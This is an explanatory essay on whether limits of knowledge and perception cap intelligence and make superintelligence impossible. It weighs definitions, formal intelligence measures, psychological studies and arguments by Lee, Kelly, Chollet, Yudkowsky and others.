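# Is intelligence limited by what an agent can know and perceive?

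## The argument and what it would have to show

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated since the 1960s whether one could exist, what might produce it and how quickly. Some doubters argue that an agent can act well only on what it knows, and that everything people know has reached them through human senses and in human concepts. They conclude that a machine that learns from people would inherit their limits, so a mind far above the human one would be impossible, or at least inconceivable to humans.

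The argument is aimed at superintelligence, which has two standard definitions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than human beings do in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's definition is broader, since it allows a few exceptions and the intellect need not be a machine. Both definitions are comparisons with people and don't require perfect knowledge, so a machine could satisfy both and still be wrong about many things.

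Good also predicted an "intelligence explosion": designing machines is an intellectual activity, so his machine could design better machines. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this passage. The forecast is about speed, and a reader can reject it and still accept the definition.

An example helps define the other basic terms. A doctor and a machine read the same patient file, which contains the history, the blood results, one scan, and a list of current medications. Each has to name the illness and pick a treatment. Knowledge here means all the usable information each holds before making any new observation, including the file and whatever each learned in training. Reasoning is how they get from that information to a diagnosis and a choice of treatment. Practical intelligence is how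 well each achieves the goal, the patient's recovery, given the information and treatments available.

Now suppose (the figures are invented) that of every hundred patients with exactly this file, eighty have illness A and twenty have illness B, and nothing in the file or in medical science distinguishes the two groups. The best policy is to diagnose A every time, which is right eighty times in a hundred. Eighty is therefore the ceiling, the best expected performance any reasoner could reach with that information and those actions. A doctor who follows hunches unrelated to the truth, diagnosing A in eighty patients and B in the other twenty, can expect to be right 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 times. If no doctor does better, the twelve points between 68 and 80 are the headroom. A new blood test that separates A from B would raise the ceiling to a hundred. Without new information of this kind,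 better reasoning could add at most the twelve points of headroom.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The more an agent knows, and the better its knowledge, the higher its practical intelligence.
2. Agents get knowledge through perception, and they sort what they perceive with concepts.
3. Human perception and human concepts have limits.
4. So human knowledge has limits, and human practical intelligence has them too.
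5. People build machines out of human knowledge, so the same limits bind the machines.
6. So a superintelligence is impossible or, in another version, people cannot conceive of one.

Few would deny that people have limits. The argument depends on the step from people to machines, and then on the word "impossible". A bathtub and a reservoir both hold a limited amount of water, but the reservoir holds far more. Likewise, machines could have limits and still greatly exceed us. To rule this out, the argument must show that the machine's limit is at or near the human one. The phrase "the same limits" in the fifth step assumes this without giving a reason.

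One possible reason is that practical intelligence depends almost entirely on knowledge, so that two readers of the same file do about equally well. The invented doctor and a machine that always says A are a counterexample in principle (68 against 80), but whether real cases look like that has to be measured. Another possible reason is that a machine's knowledge can never exceed its teachers'. That would be true only if the machine never combined what different people know separately, never ran a test of its own and never read an instrument before any person had.

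### Who holds which part

Writers who press this kind of objection mostly hold a stretch of the chain, and some of them drop the last step.

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023) begins with chess, which he thinks has misled people. When he wrote, the best chess program, Stockfish, had an Elo rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would be expected to score 1.7 points in a hundred games against Stockfish, though programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools. Better algorithms and more computing power can always improve a chess program, because chess has perfect information and simple, fixed rules. But Lee argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computation in translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation.

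Lee's main illustration is a physics student. As a freshman she learns fast but solves physics problems badly. Psychologists would say she has fluid intelligence, the general capacity to learn and solve novel problems, but lacks crystallised intelligence, the skill that comes from having learned. She quickly learns the discoveries of Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr, then slows down in graduate school because the textbooks she hasn't read mostly cover what she already knows. If twenty textbooks took her to the frontier of physics, reading two hundred would not make her superhuman. Lee expects AI performance on many tasks to start levelling off around the human level for the same reason, once the systems have reached the frontier of human knowledge.

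The example shows that more words need not mean more knowledge. But Lee's comparison varies only the number of books, so it cannot rule out that a student with far higher fluid intelligence could draw conclusions from the same twenty books that nobody has drawn yet. No one is at the frontier of every field, so a machine that levelled off at the frontier in all of them would have more breadth than any individual. It would still only match the best specialist in each field, so it would fall short of both Good's definition and Bostrom's.

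In an interview with Bostrom, Lee raised a related objection, that new technology takes long trial and error, as when Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could search a huge range of possible designs for one that works despite what the designer doesn't know, and so needs little measurement. On that view, better reasoning partly makes up for missing data. Lee doubts that it goes very far, and the exchange didn't settle how large the effect is. A reader who commented on Lee's essay instead disputed the contrast with chess. The rules of chess don't assign a rook five points; people learned that value from playing, and programmers wrote it into their programs. So chess programs use knowledge too, and later ones acquired it by playing against themselves.

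Lee still calls it "entirely possible" that AI systems will eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. But he rejects the stronger thesis that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. Computing power is useful for any task, but knowledge of French literature doesn't help with rockets, so he expects many different systems, each strong where the organisation behind it has the relevant knowledge.

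Tangerine, who writes on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the premise more strongly. In *Limits to Learning*, which argues from the history of human culture, Tangerine calls data a fundamental limit on intelligence "no matter its substrate", whether in brains or silicon. In the same essay, Tangerine answers "Of course" to the question of whether a machine can be more intelligent than a human, then lists constraints.

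James La Forte does argue that superintelligence is impossible. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, he says a superintelligence must produce accurate knowledge without any experiments, such as a formula for a new material that works on the first try. He argues that this would take a perfect simulation of the world inside the machine, which would need infinite computing power. He may be right, but neither Good nor Bostrom required a superintelligence to do this. La Forte also expects that we will soon have what he calls "supercharged general intelligence", similar to having millions of the smartest people in a field working around the clock. Much of what other writers mean by superintelligence would fit that description, so much of his disagreement with them is about how to define the word.

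Some arguments for impossibility do not depend on the chain above. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that even a machine equal to people is mathematically impossible. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they argue that the brain and nervous system are a complex dynamic system, and that mathematical models of such systems are limited. If they are right, it hardly matters how much a machine knows, but an error in their case would not weaken the argument from knowledge.

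### Four conclusions that need different evidence

"Intelligence has limits" can mean at least four things:

- There is a ceiling on what any intelligence can achieve.
- The ceiling lies near the human level.
- The climb towards the ceiling is slow.
- People cannot conceive of anything above themselves.

To show that a ceiling exists, it is enough to prove that, for at least one task, the available information does not determine the answer. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses weather forecasting as an example. Small uncertainties in the state of the atmosphere grow exponentially, and after about ten days the forecasts of large simulations are worse than a guess from historical climate data. Better instruments and models can extend that limit somewhat, but part of the uncertainty comes from physics, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. People who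 expect superintelligence can accept all of this.

The existence of a ceiling doesn't show how close people are to it. In the patient-file example, the ceiling is eighty whether the best doctor scores seventy-nine or fifty. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways in which headroom can be small: a task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it. They add that many other tasks undoubtedly leave ample headroom. To show that the ceiling is near the human level, a sceptic would have to estimate the ceiling and measure the best human performance, task by task, across a wide range of fields. A single example is weak evidence for either side. Because superintelligence means a large lead in nearly every field, the sceptic needs to show small headroom only in a good share of the important ones.

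The technology writer Kevin Kelly conflates the claim that intelligence has a limit with the claim that the limit is near human level. Kelly (2017) observes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, infers that reason is finite too, and then asks what evidence there is that the limit "is not us". The question is fair, but knowing that reason is finite doesn't help answer it. Speed is also finite, yet light travels at about 300 million metres per second and the fastest sprinters reach about twelve. Kelly himself grants that calculators and search engines already exceed people in particular kinds of thinking, so human ability was not the limit there. He would rather call such machines different than smarter. Among the replies, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually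 surpass ours. More usefully, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs which constrain evolved brains need not constrain intelligence in general. This removes one reason to think the limit is near human level, but doesn't establish how high it is.

Showing that intelligence will rise slowly would require evidence about how long the necessary experiments take and how many of them a better reasoner could skip. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an answer to a magazine's annual question that shares its title with his later book, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. Kelly replies, in effect, that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider, and that no amount of thought speeds up a cell's metabolism. His "nothing new"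 is too strong, because it assumes that physicists have already learned everything they can from existing data. The need to wait for cells is harder to avoid. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the time experiments take holds back even a very intelligent agent. All of this could be true even if intelligence eventually rises far above the human level. If learning to tell illness A from illness B takes a five-year trial, the machine and the doctor both have to wait five years, but the result then raises the limit on how well each can diagnose.

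The claim that a superintelligence is inconceivable depends on what "conceivable" means. In the weaker sense, something is conceivable if reasoning finds no contradiction in it. In the stronger sense, someone must be able to positively imagine it in detail. Showing that a superintelligence is inconceivable in the weaker sense requires deriving a contradiction from its description, which looks difficult if the description only says that it outperforms us. One doctor can already out-diagnose another from the same file, and there is no obvious contradiction in something that out-diagnoses the best doctor by a wide margin, at least where diagnosis can still be improved. It is easier to concede that a superintelligence is inconceivable in the stronger sense. Nobody can say in advance which moves Stockfish will play against Carlsen, but anyone can say who will win. The claim is also hard to reconcile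 with the claim that the ceiling on intelligence lies near the human level, since anyone who says that nothing lies far above us needs enough of an idea of what would be there to rule it out.

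## Choosing a measure of intelligence that leaves the question open

The argument's first premise is that practical intelligence rises with knowledge. Testing this requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't make the premise true or false by definition. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge a person already has. On that definition, anyone who memorises a railway timetable becomes a little more intelligent, and no experiment could show otherwise. A measure that deducts points for knowledge has the opposite fault, because it makes the premise false before anyone runs a test.

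Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether Henmon's definition would make a library intelligent. In their view, knowledge counts toward intelligence only if an agent can use it. They reviewed dozens of definitions, summarized their common core as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically.

### Universal intelligence and its maximum

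In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change the guess.

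An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with a weight for each:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate (including the odds, where chance plays a part) and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
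- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
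- Υ is the result, which lies between 0 and 1.

The formula does not include knowledge, so it leaves open whether knowledge limits intelligence. A player who already knows that the coins are biased will do better than one who has to find out, but only until the second player learns it too. Specialised knowledge may add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The simple program can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

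The measure depends only on behaviour, so an agent that works out the right action gets the same score as one that had the answer stored from the start. This is a drawback for judging the argument from knowledge, because we can't tell from a high Υ how much of the performance comes from knowledge and how much from reasoning.

Legg and Hutter identify the agent with the highest possible score as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI starts with no observations, so the most intelligent agent on this measure begins with no knowledge of its particular world. It makes up for that with unlimited computation, and no real computer could run it. The measure itself has a related problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the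 Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the true value of Υ in the limit, which makes it difficult to build a practical test.

A maximum score doesn't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) compares tic-tac-toe, where nobody can play better than the known best strategy, with chess, where finding the best strategy would take more computation than anyone can perform, so players can keep improving without ever reaching it. Hutter also shows that a bounded score can be stretched. Replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The agents stay in the same order, but the gaps near the top become much larger, so whether a machine could "greatly" exceed people depends partly on the scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but adds that a tiny lead on it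 might still decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

Hutter then asks where people fall on the scale. They might be so low that machines could far surpass them, or so close to the top that machines with enormous computing power, but with similar limits on what they can take in and do, would be more intelligent without being incomprehensible. The argument from knowledge depends on the second possibility, which Hutter doubts but says he cannot rule out. Legg and Hutter don't know the answer either. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

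Even an exact figure for people would depend on the weights. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent's skill in a complicated field such as medicine adds very little to Υ.

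### Measures with a verdict on knowledge built in

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He measures how efficiently a system turns information into new skills. In simplified form, a task contributes this much to the score:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

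Priors are the part of the solution that the system had from the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in training and what the system had from the start. The full formula averages over possible courses of training and then over a chosen range of tasks.

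Chollet's measure has knowledge in the denominator, so if two systems reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed more knowledge gets the lower score. This makes the premise false by definition. A program that can already do the task before any training scores close to zero. Chollet does not offer this as the one true definition, and he sees no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

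Psychologists have long separated the two factors as fluid and crystallised intelligence, which Lee's physics student illustrates. Raymond Cattell, who popularised the distinction, held that crystallised intelligence consists of habits of judgement that people first built up in some field using fluid ability and that no longer require fresh insight. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, argues that the idea came from Donald Hebb, who called the two Intelligence A and Intelligence B. Extra knowledge should not raise the score on a fluid test, which uses problems that acquired knowledge cannot solve, but it must raise the score on a crystallised test, which asks for knowledge. The two kinds of intelligence also change differently with age. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* summarises Cattell's view that fluid intelligence rises until young adulthood, levels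 off and then declines, while crystallised intelligence can keep rising well into adulthood. A sixty-year-old professor may therefore score higher than her best student on a crystallised test but lower on a fluid one.

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman calls the same pair intelligence-as-process and intelligence-as-knowledge. *Interest–Ability Profiles* describes his model, in which people use the first to acquire the second. Ackerman (2022) notes in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* that most one-on-one intelligence tests since the earliest Binet–Simon scales have mixed the two, combining memory and reasoning questions with questions on vocabulary and general information. A person's overall IQ therefore rises with knowledge partly because the test includes knowledge questions.

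In a passage that *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* quotes, Cattell also claimed that this year's crystallised ability depends causally on last year's fluid ability and interest in school work. If he was right, people who know more will often reason better too, so a correlation between knowledge and success could be due to either knowledge or reasoning.

The same difficulty affects the best-known research on "practical intelligence". Robert Sternberg used the phrase for one of three parts of intelligence, alongside the analytical and the creative. His meaning is narrower than the one in the argument's first premise. He and his colleagues measured it with tests of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at work without being taught. A typical question describes a situation on the job and lists possible responses. Test-takers rate each response, and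 they score higher the closer their ratings are to those of experts. Sternberg's group reported that the scores correlated with performance at work but only weakly with IQ. They concluded that practical intelligence is largely separate from *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Linda Gottfredson, who describes *g* as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity, replied that the group had reported its results selectively and had not shown that practical intelligence was a separate ability. Whoever is right, the test scores alone cannot support the premise, because the test measures relevant knowledge and so by definition rates people who have more of it as more practically intelligent. The scores' correlation with performance at work is evidence, because it could have been zero. But people with more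 *g* may also pick up more know-how, so the correlation alone does not isolate the effect of knowledge.

### Same knowledge, same budget

Luuk avoids this problem by holding knowledge fixed. His definition of epistemic intelligence compares two systems in the same field, with the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget. Accessible knowledge is everything relevant that a system can read without running new experiments or gaining new permissions. Each system receives a task and returns a ranked list of hypotheses, and an agreed test accepts or rejects each one. Each place on the list has a weight at least as large as that of the place below it. The score is the total weight of the accepted hypotheses divided by the total weight of all the places. For example, if three places have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the first and third hypotheses pass, the system scores (3 + 1) ÷ 6, or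 about 0.67. The system with the higher expected score across many tasks is more intelligent in that field.

If two systems have equal knowledge and equal budgets, a lasting difference in their scores must come from what they do with the knowledge. To measure the effect of knowledge, we keep the system and the budget the same and enlarge the library. Either experiment could find no difference, so the premise stays open. The budget has to stay fixed because, as Hutter points out, an agent that runs faster than its surroundings has longer to think about each observation and may make better decisions without any new information.

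The conditions are hard to meet exactly. A doctor cannot unlearn thirty years of practice, and nobody can list everything a trained model learned from its data. Luuk also counts a proposition as knowledge only if it has passed an agreed test, which excludes many rules of thumb that doctors rely on. An experimenter can give the doctor and the model the same patient file, but the match will only be approximate.

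Elsewhere in the same paper, Luuk does build the premise into a formula for an agent's competence, IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions open to the agent. If K is zero, the first term is zero however intelligent the agent is. Luuk defends this with the example of Archimedes, who could not have reached the theory of relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments that prompted it. The example is a persuasive case that missing prerequisites can prevent a discovery. But Luuk offers the formula as a way to account for competence, not as a law established by measurement, so it isn't evidence that knowledge matters more than reasoning.

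Ranking programs by skill can give the opposite order from ranking them by how efficiently they learn. Suppose (the figures are invented) that program A has learned from 1,000 patient records and correctly diagnoses 85 of every 100 new patients, while program B has learned from only 100 records and correctly diagnoses 80. A was getting 65 right after its first 100 records and needed 500 to reach 80. Both programs have the same computing budget and started with no medical knowledge, and each record counts as one unit of experience.

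| Measure | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses now | 85 | 80 | A |
| Records learned | 1,000 | 100 | A |
| Skill per unit of experience on reaching 80 (simplified from Chollet) | 80 ÷ 500 = 0.16 | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 | B |
| Correct diagnoses after the same 100 records (one hypothesis per patient, following Luuk) | 65 | 80 | B |

A hospital that needs a program today should choose A. People who disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent may still agree on every number in the table. The table doesn't show how B would do with 1,000 records. B might reach 95 or gain nothing, and we could find out only by running a trial. Judging the argument from knowledge requires three measurements: how well agents do as they are (the first row), how well they do when they know the same things (the last row), and how much each gains from knowing more (trials of this kind).

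Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that definitions based on goals take the agent, its goals and its environment for granted. In their view, general intelligence begins with working out what the problem is. This objection is fair for scientific research, where finding the right question can be most of the work. It matters less when the problem is already given, as when a doctor has a patient to treat.

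### Whether intelligence has a single scale

All these comparisons assume that it makes sense to call one agent more intelligent than another. Kelly denies this for minds of different kinds, because he thinks intelligence has many dimensions and no common measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. We could try to score a system by listing every type of task, giving each a weight and combining the system's results into one number. One set of weights might give it a score of 3.56, but another equally reasonable set would give it a very different score. They also see no principled way to weigh fluid against crystallised intelligence, so on their view no agent in the table is the most intelligent overall.

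Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, and prone to errors no person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that a system could therefore make an absurd mistake and still have general intelligence, or get a high IQ score without having broad abilities. Chollet agrees that no universal scale of intelligence exists and compares intelligence with physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate, so one could speak of general fitness, yet even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. He proposes measuring intelligence over the range of tasks that matter to people.

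This is a good objection to the claim that a machine is, say, 3.7 times as intelligent as a person. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition compares performance in each domain without adding the domains up. An agent that does better than another in every domain also scores higher overall under any positive weighting of the domains. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, concedes that intelligence is not one quantity but adds that this did not stop people from far outdoing chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a large lead doesn't require a single scale, but it doesn't show that machines will gain such a lead over people.

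Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will surpass people in every domain. They think people will probably keep some strengths for as long as human and machine architectures differ, and they cite manual dexterity and the reliable reading of everyday scenes as current examples. This forecast doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. A few remaining human strengths would also be compatible with Bostrom's "virtually all". If a machine led people by 10 points in 98 domains and trailed them by 40 points in the other two, people would score higher overall only if those two domains carried more than a fifth of the total weight.

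## Testing whether performance follows knowledge

An experiment on chess players comes close to changing only what the reasoner knows. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Of roughly two dozen pieces, the master placed about sixteen correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's lead disappeared, and all three players could place only a few correctly.

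The master had the same memory in both tests, so a better general memory can't explain the first result. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and remember each group as one item. A random position contains few such groups.

The original study had only one player at each level. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that strong players usually remember even random boards slightly better than weaker players do. They still attributed this to knowledge, because a player who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them by chance on a scrambled board. But these experiments measure memory, and a player who remembers a position still has to find a good move. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of chess skill and found an average correlation of about 0.24 with fluid reasoning, and a weaker one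 among ranked players. Reasoning ability is therefore somewhat related to chess skill, but it doesn't predict well who will win.

Studies of job performance have found something similar. John Hunter (1986) pooled fourteen studies in which workers took tests of general mental ability and job knowledge, and examiners scored them on samples of the work. Hunter estimated that mental ability affected performance more through job knowledge than directly. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) found the same among about 1,500 soldiers in four jobs, with only a small direct effect. On this evidence, bright workers do better mostly because they have learned more about the job.

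This supports the premise, although some of that knowledge comes from reasoning ability, as Cattell's theory would predict. The method assumes rather than tests that ability leads to knowledge and knowledge to performance. In Hunter's data, the direct effect of ability on performance was larger in civilian jobs than in military ones, perhaps because military drill leaves workers less to figure out.

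### What people inherit

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a much broader case for knowledge in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people owe most of their abilities to know-how that no individual could have invented, which each generation copies from the last and slightly improves. He cites an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. Children and chimpanzees both solved about 68 per cent of the problems about space, quantity and cause. The children were far ahead only on the social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone else.

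Henrich also describes something close to a natural experiment. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors badly needed these tools but went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again. Their brains presumably worked as well as their grandparents' had, but they could not hunt as well until they regained the knowledge. This is only one case, reconstructed from later accounts, but it is hard to explain unless knowledge made most of the difference.

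In *Limits to Learning*, Tangerine takes Henrich's account further and calls the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans "small to none". On this view, people absorb counting, language and other skills from those around them simply because they have a strong instinct to imitate. Tangerine gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they didn't know how the Inuit built igloos and hunted.

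That claim goes further than the evidence. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, among many of the same things that children learn from, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk. Tangerine can reply that chimpanzees lack the instinct to imitate, but that is a difference between brains. In the same essay, Tangerine says that larger neural networks learn more from the same data, and suggests that human brains grew for a similar reason. Inherited knowledge can explain much more of a modern engineer's advantage over a Stone Age hunter than of the engineer's advantage over a chimpanzee.

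Luuk's argument about Archimedes and relativity concerns people with similar brains. Luuk imagines the progress from prehistory to relativity as a thousand steps, with Archimedes at step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. He infers that nobody, however intelligent, could get from step 150 to step 950 in a lifetime, and that this is why less gifted people today can solve problems Archimedes could not.

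The numbers are only illustrative, and missing groundwork doesn't explain everything. Archimedes' contemporaries also stood at about step 150, and they did not work out the volume of a sphere. In the comments on Tangerine's essay, one reader agreed that Einstein could not have discovered general relativity a thousand years earlier, but denied that anyone with a university education in his day could have done it. Tangerine replied that if Einstein had died as a baby, physics would not still be stuck with Newton. They could both be right, since a rare reasoner might make a discovery some years before others would have. On Luuk's scale, Einstein covered the last fifty steps, but we can't tell from his example whether a much better reasoner at step 950 would have covered fifty or three hundred.

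### Is the environment the bottleneck?

François Chollet, whose measure of intelligence penalises built-in knowledge, argued in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". He regards a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people, books and tools. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory. Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

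Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He infers that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for some kind of problem. Yudkowsky replies that the average includes worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He gives the example of a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. A player who knows this predicts well from the first toss. A player who knows nothing can use Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a couple of hundred tosses, the second player predicts about as well as the first, so a good learning rule has made up for the missing knowledge. If the coin instead lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the second player soon adjusts, but a player who can only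 say "73 per cent" keeps predicting badly.

Chollet points to feral children, who grow up without human culture and never acquire language. Yudkowsky answers that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Children could be expected to grow up among people, so natural selection did not favor genes that could substitute for that upbringing. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Chollet's observation that a human brain without any culture performs badly, which is what the premise predicts.

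Chollet next argues that if brains were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and gain extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was no evidence about whether people could. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also responded to the essay, accepts that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who had a rather sad life. But he thinks that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science. Differences in success among people are therefore weak evidence about minds that differ from ours more than we differ from each other.

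Chollet also argues that civilisation, with its books, computers and billions of people, produces most of what we credit to individual brains, so no single machine could replace it. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, and argues that people's abilities don't add up when they can communicate only through slow human speech. The example shows that groups can be inefficient, but chess is unusually easy for one mind to hold, whereas nobody could have built a passenger jet alone.

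Chollet says science has progressed at a roughly steady rate even though its tools keep improving, because bottlenecks elsewhere offset the gains. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy, while Barak believes science is accelerating. None of them offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

The claim that environment is the "bottleneck" can be tested, because it implies that better brains in today's environment would change almost nothing. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but get no new physics or biology experiments, and he guesses that AI progress might speed up fifty times. For Chollet to be right, progress would have to stay at nearly the same speed, and his examples don't show that it would. They show what happens to a brain deprived of its environment, and we can't infer from that what a better brain would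 do in the same environment. Yudkowsky's examples are weak for a different reason, which is that many come from chess and Go, where a program can generate its own data by playing, as Tangerine notes of AlphaGo Zero.

### Hand-written and learned knowledge

In AI, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the premise a plan for building systems. Their paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991) calls it the "knowledge principle", which holds that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to a task. Some evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from interviews with specialists. These programs had done well in narrow fields such as diagnosing infections, with fairly simple reasoning, but they made absurd mistakes just outside their fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought broader knowledge would fix this, including the common sense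 that textbooks leave out.

Lenat had started building such a system, Cyc, in 1984. His staff wrote facts and rules in formal logic, for example that people stay dead once they die. When Cyc had enough of these, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading, and Lenat and Feigenbaum expected it to reach that point in the 1990s.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith replied in the same year with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from the plausible intuition that intelligence needs knowledge to a particular way of storing it, without first explaining what knowledge is. A reader of an encyclopaedia can apply its words to actual situations, but the entries do not contain that ability. On Smith's view, a machine could store millions of sentences and still be unable to apply them.

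By 2017 Cyc contained more than 24 million rules and assertions, which had taken over a thousand person-years to build. It found some commercial and government uses, but it never became able to learn by reading instead of relying on hand-coding, and Lenat died in 2023 without having shown general intelligence in it. Defenders of the knowledge principle can still argue that 24 million assertions are too few, or that logic was the wrong format. But Cyc does show that counting stored facts is a bad way to measure knowledge, since a fact that the system can't find or apply at the right moment contributes nothing.

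Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a stronger conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. General methods that could use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook them.

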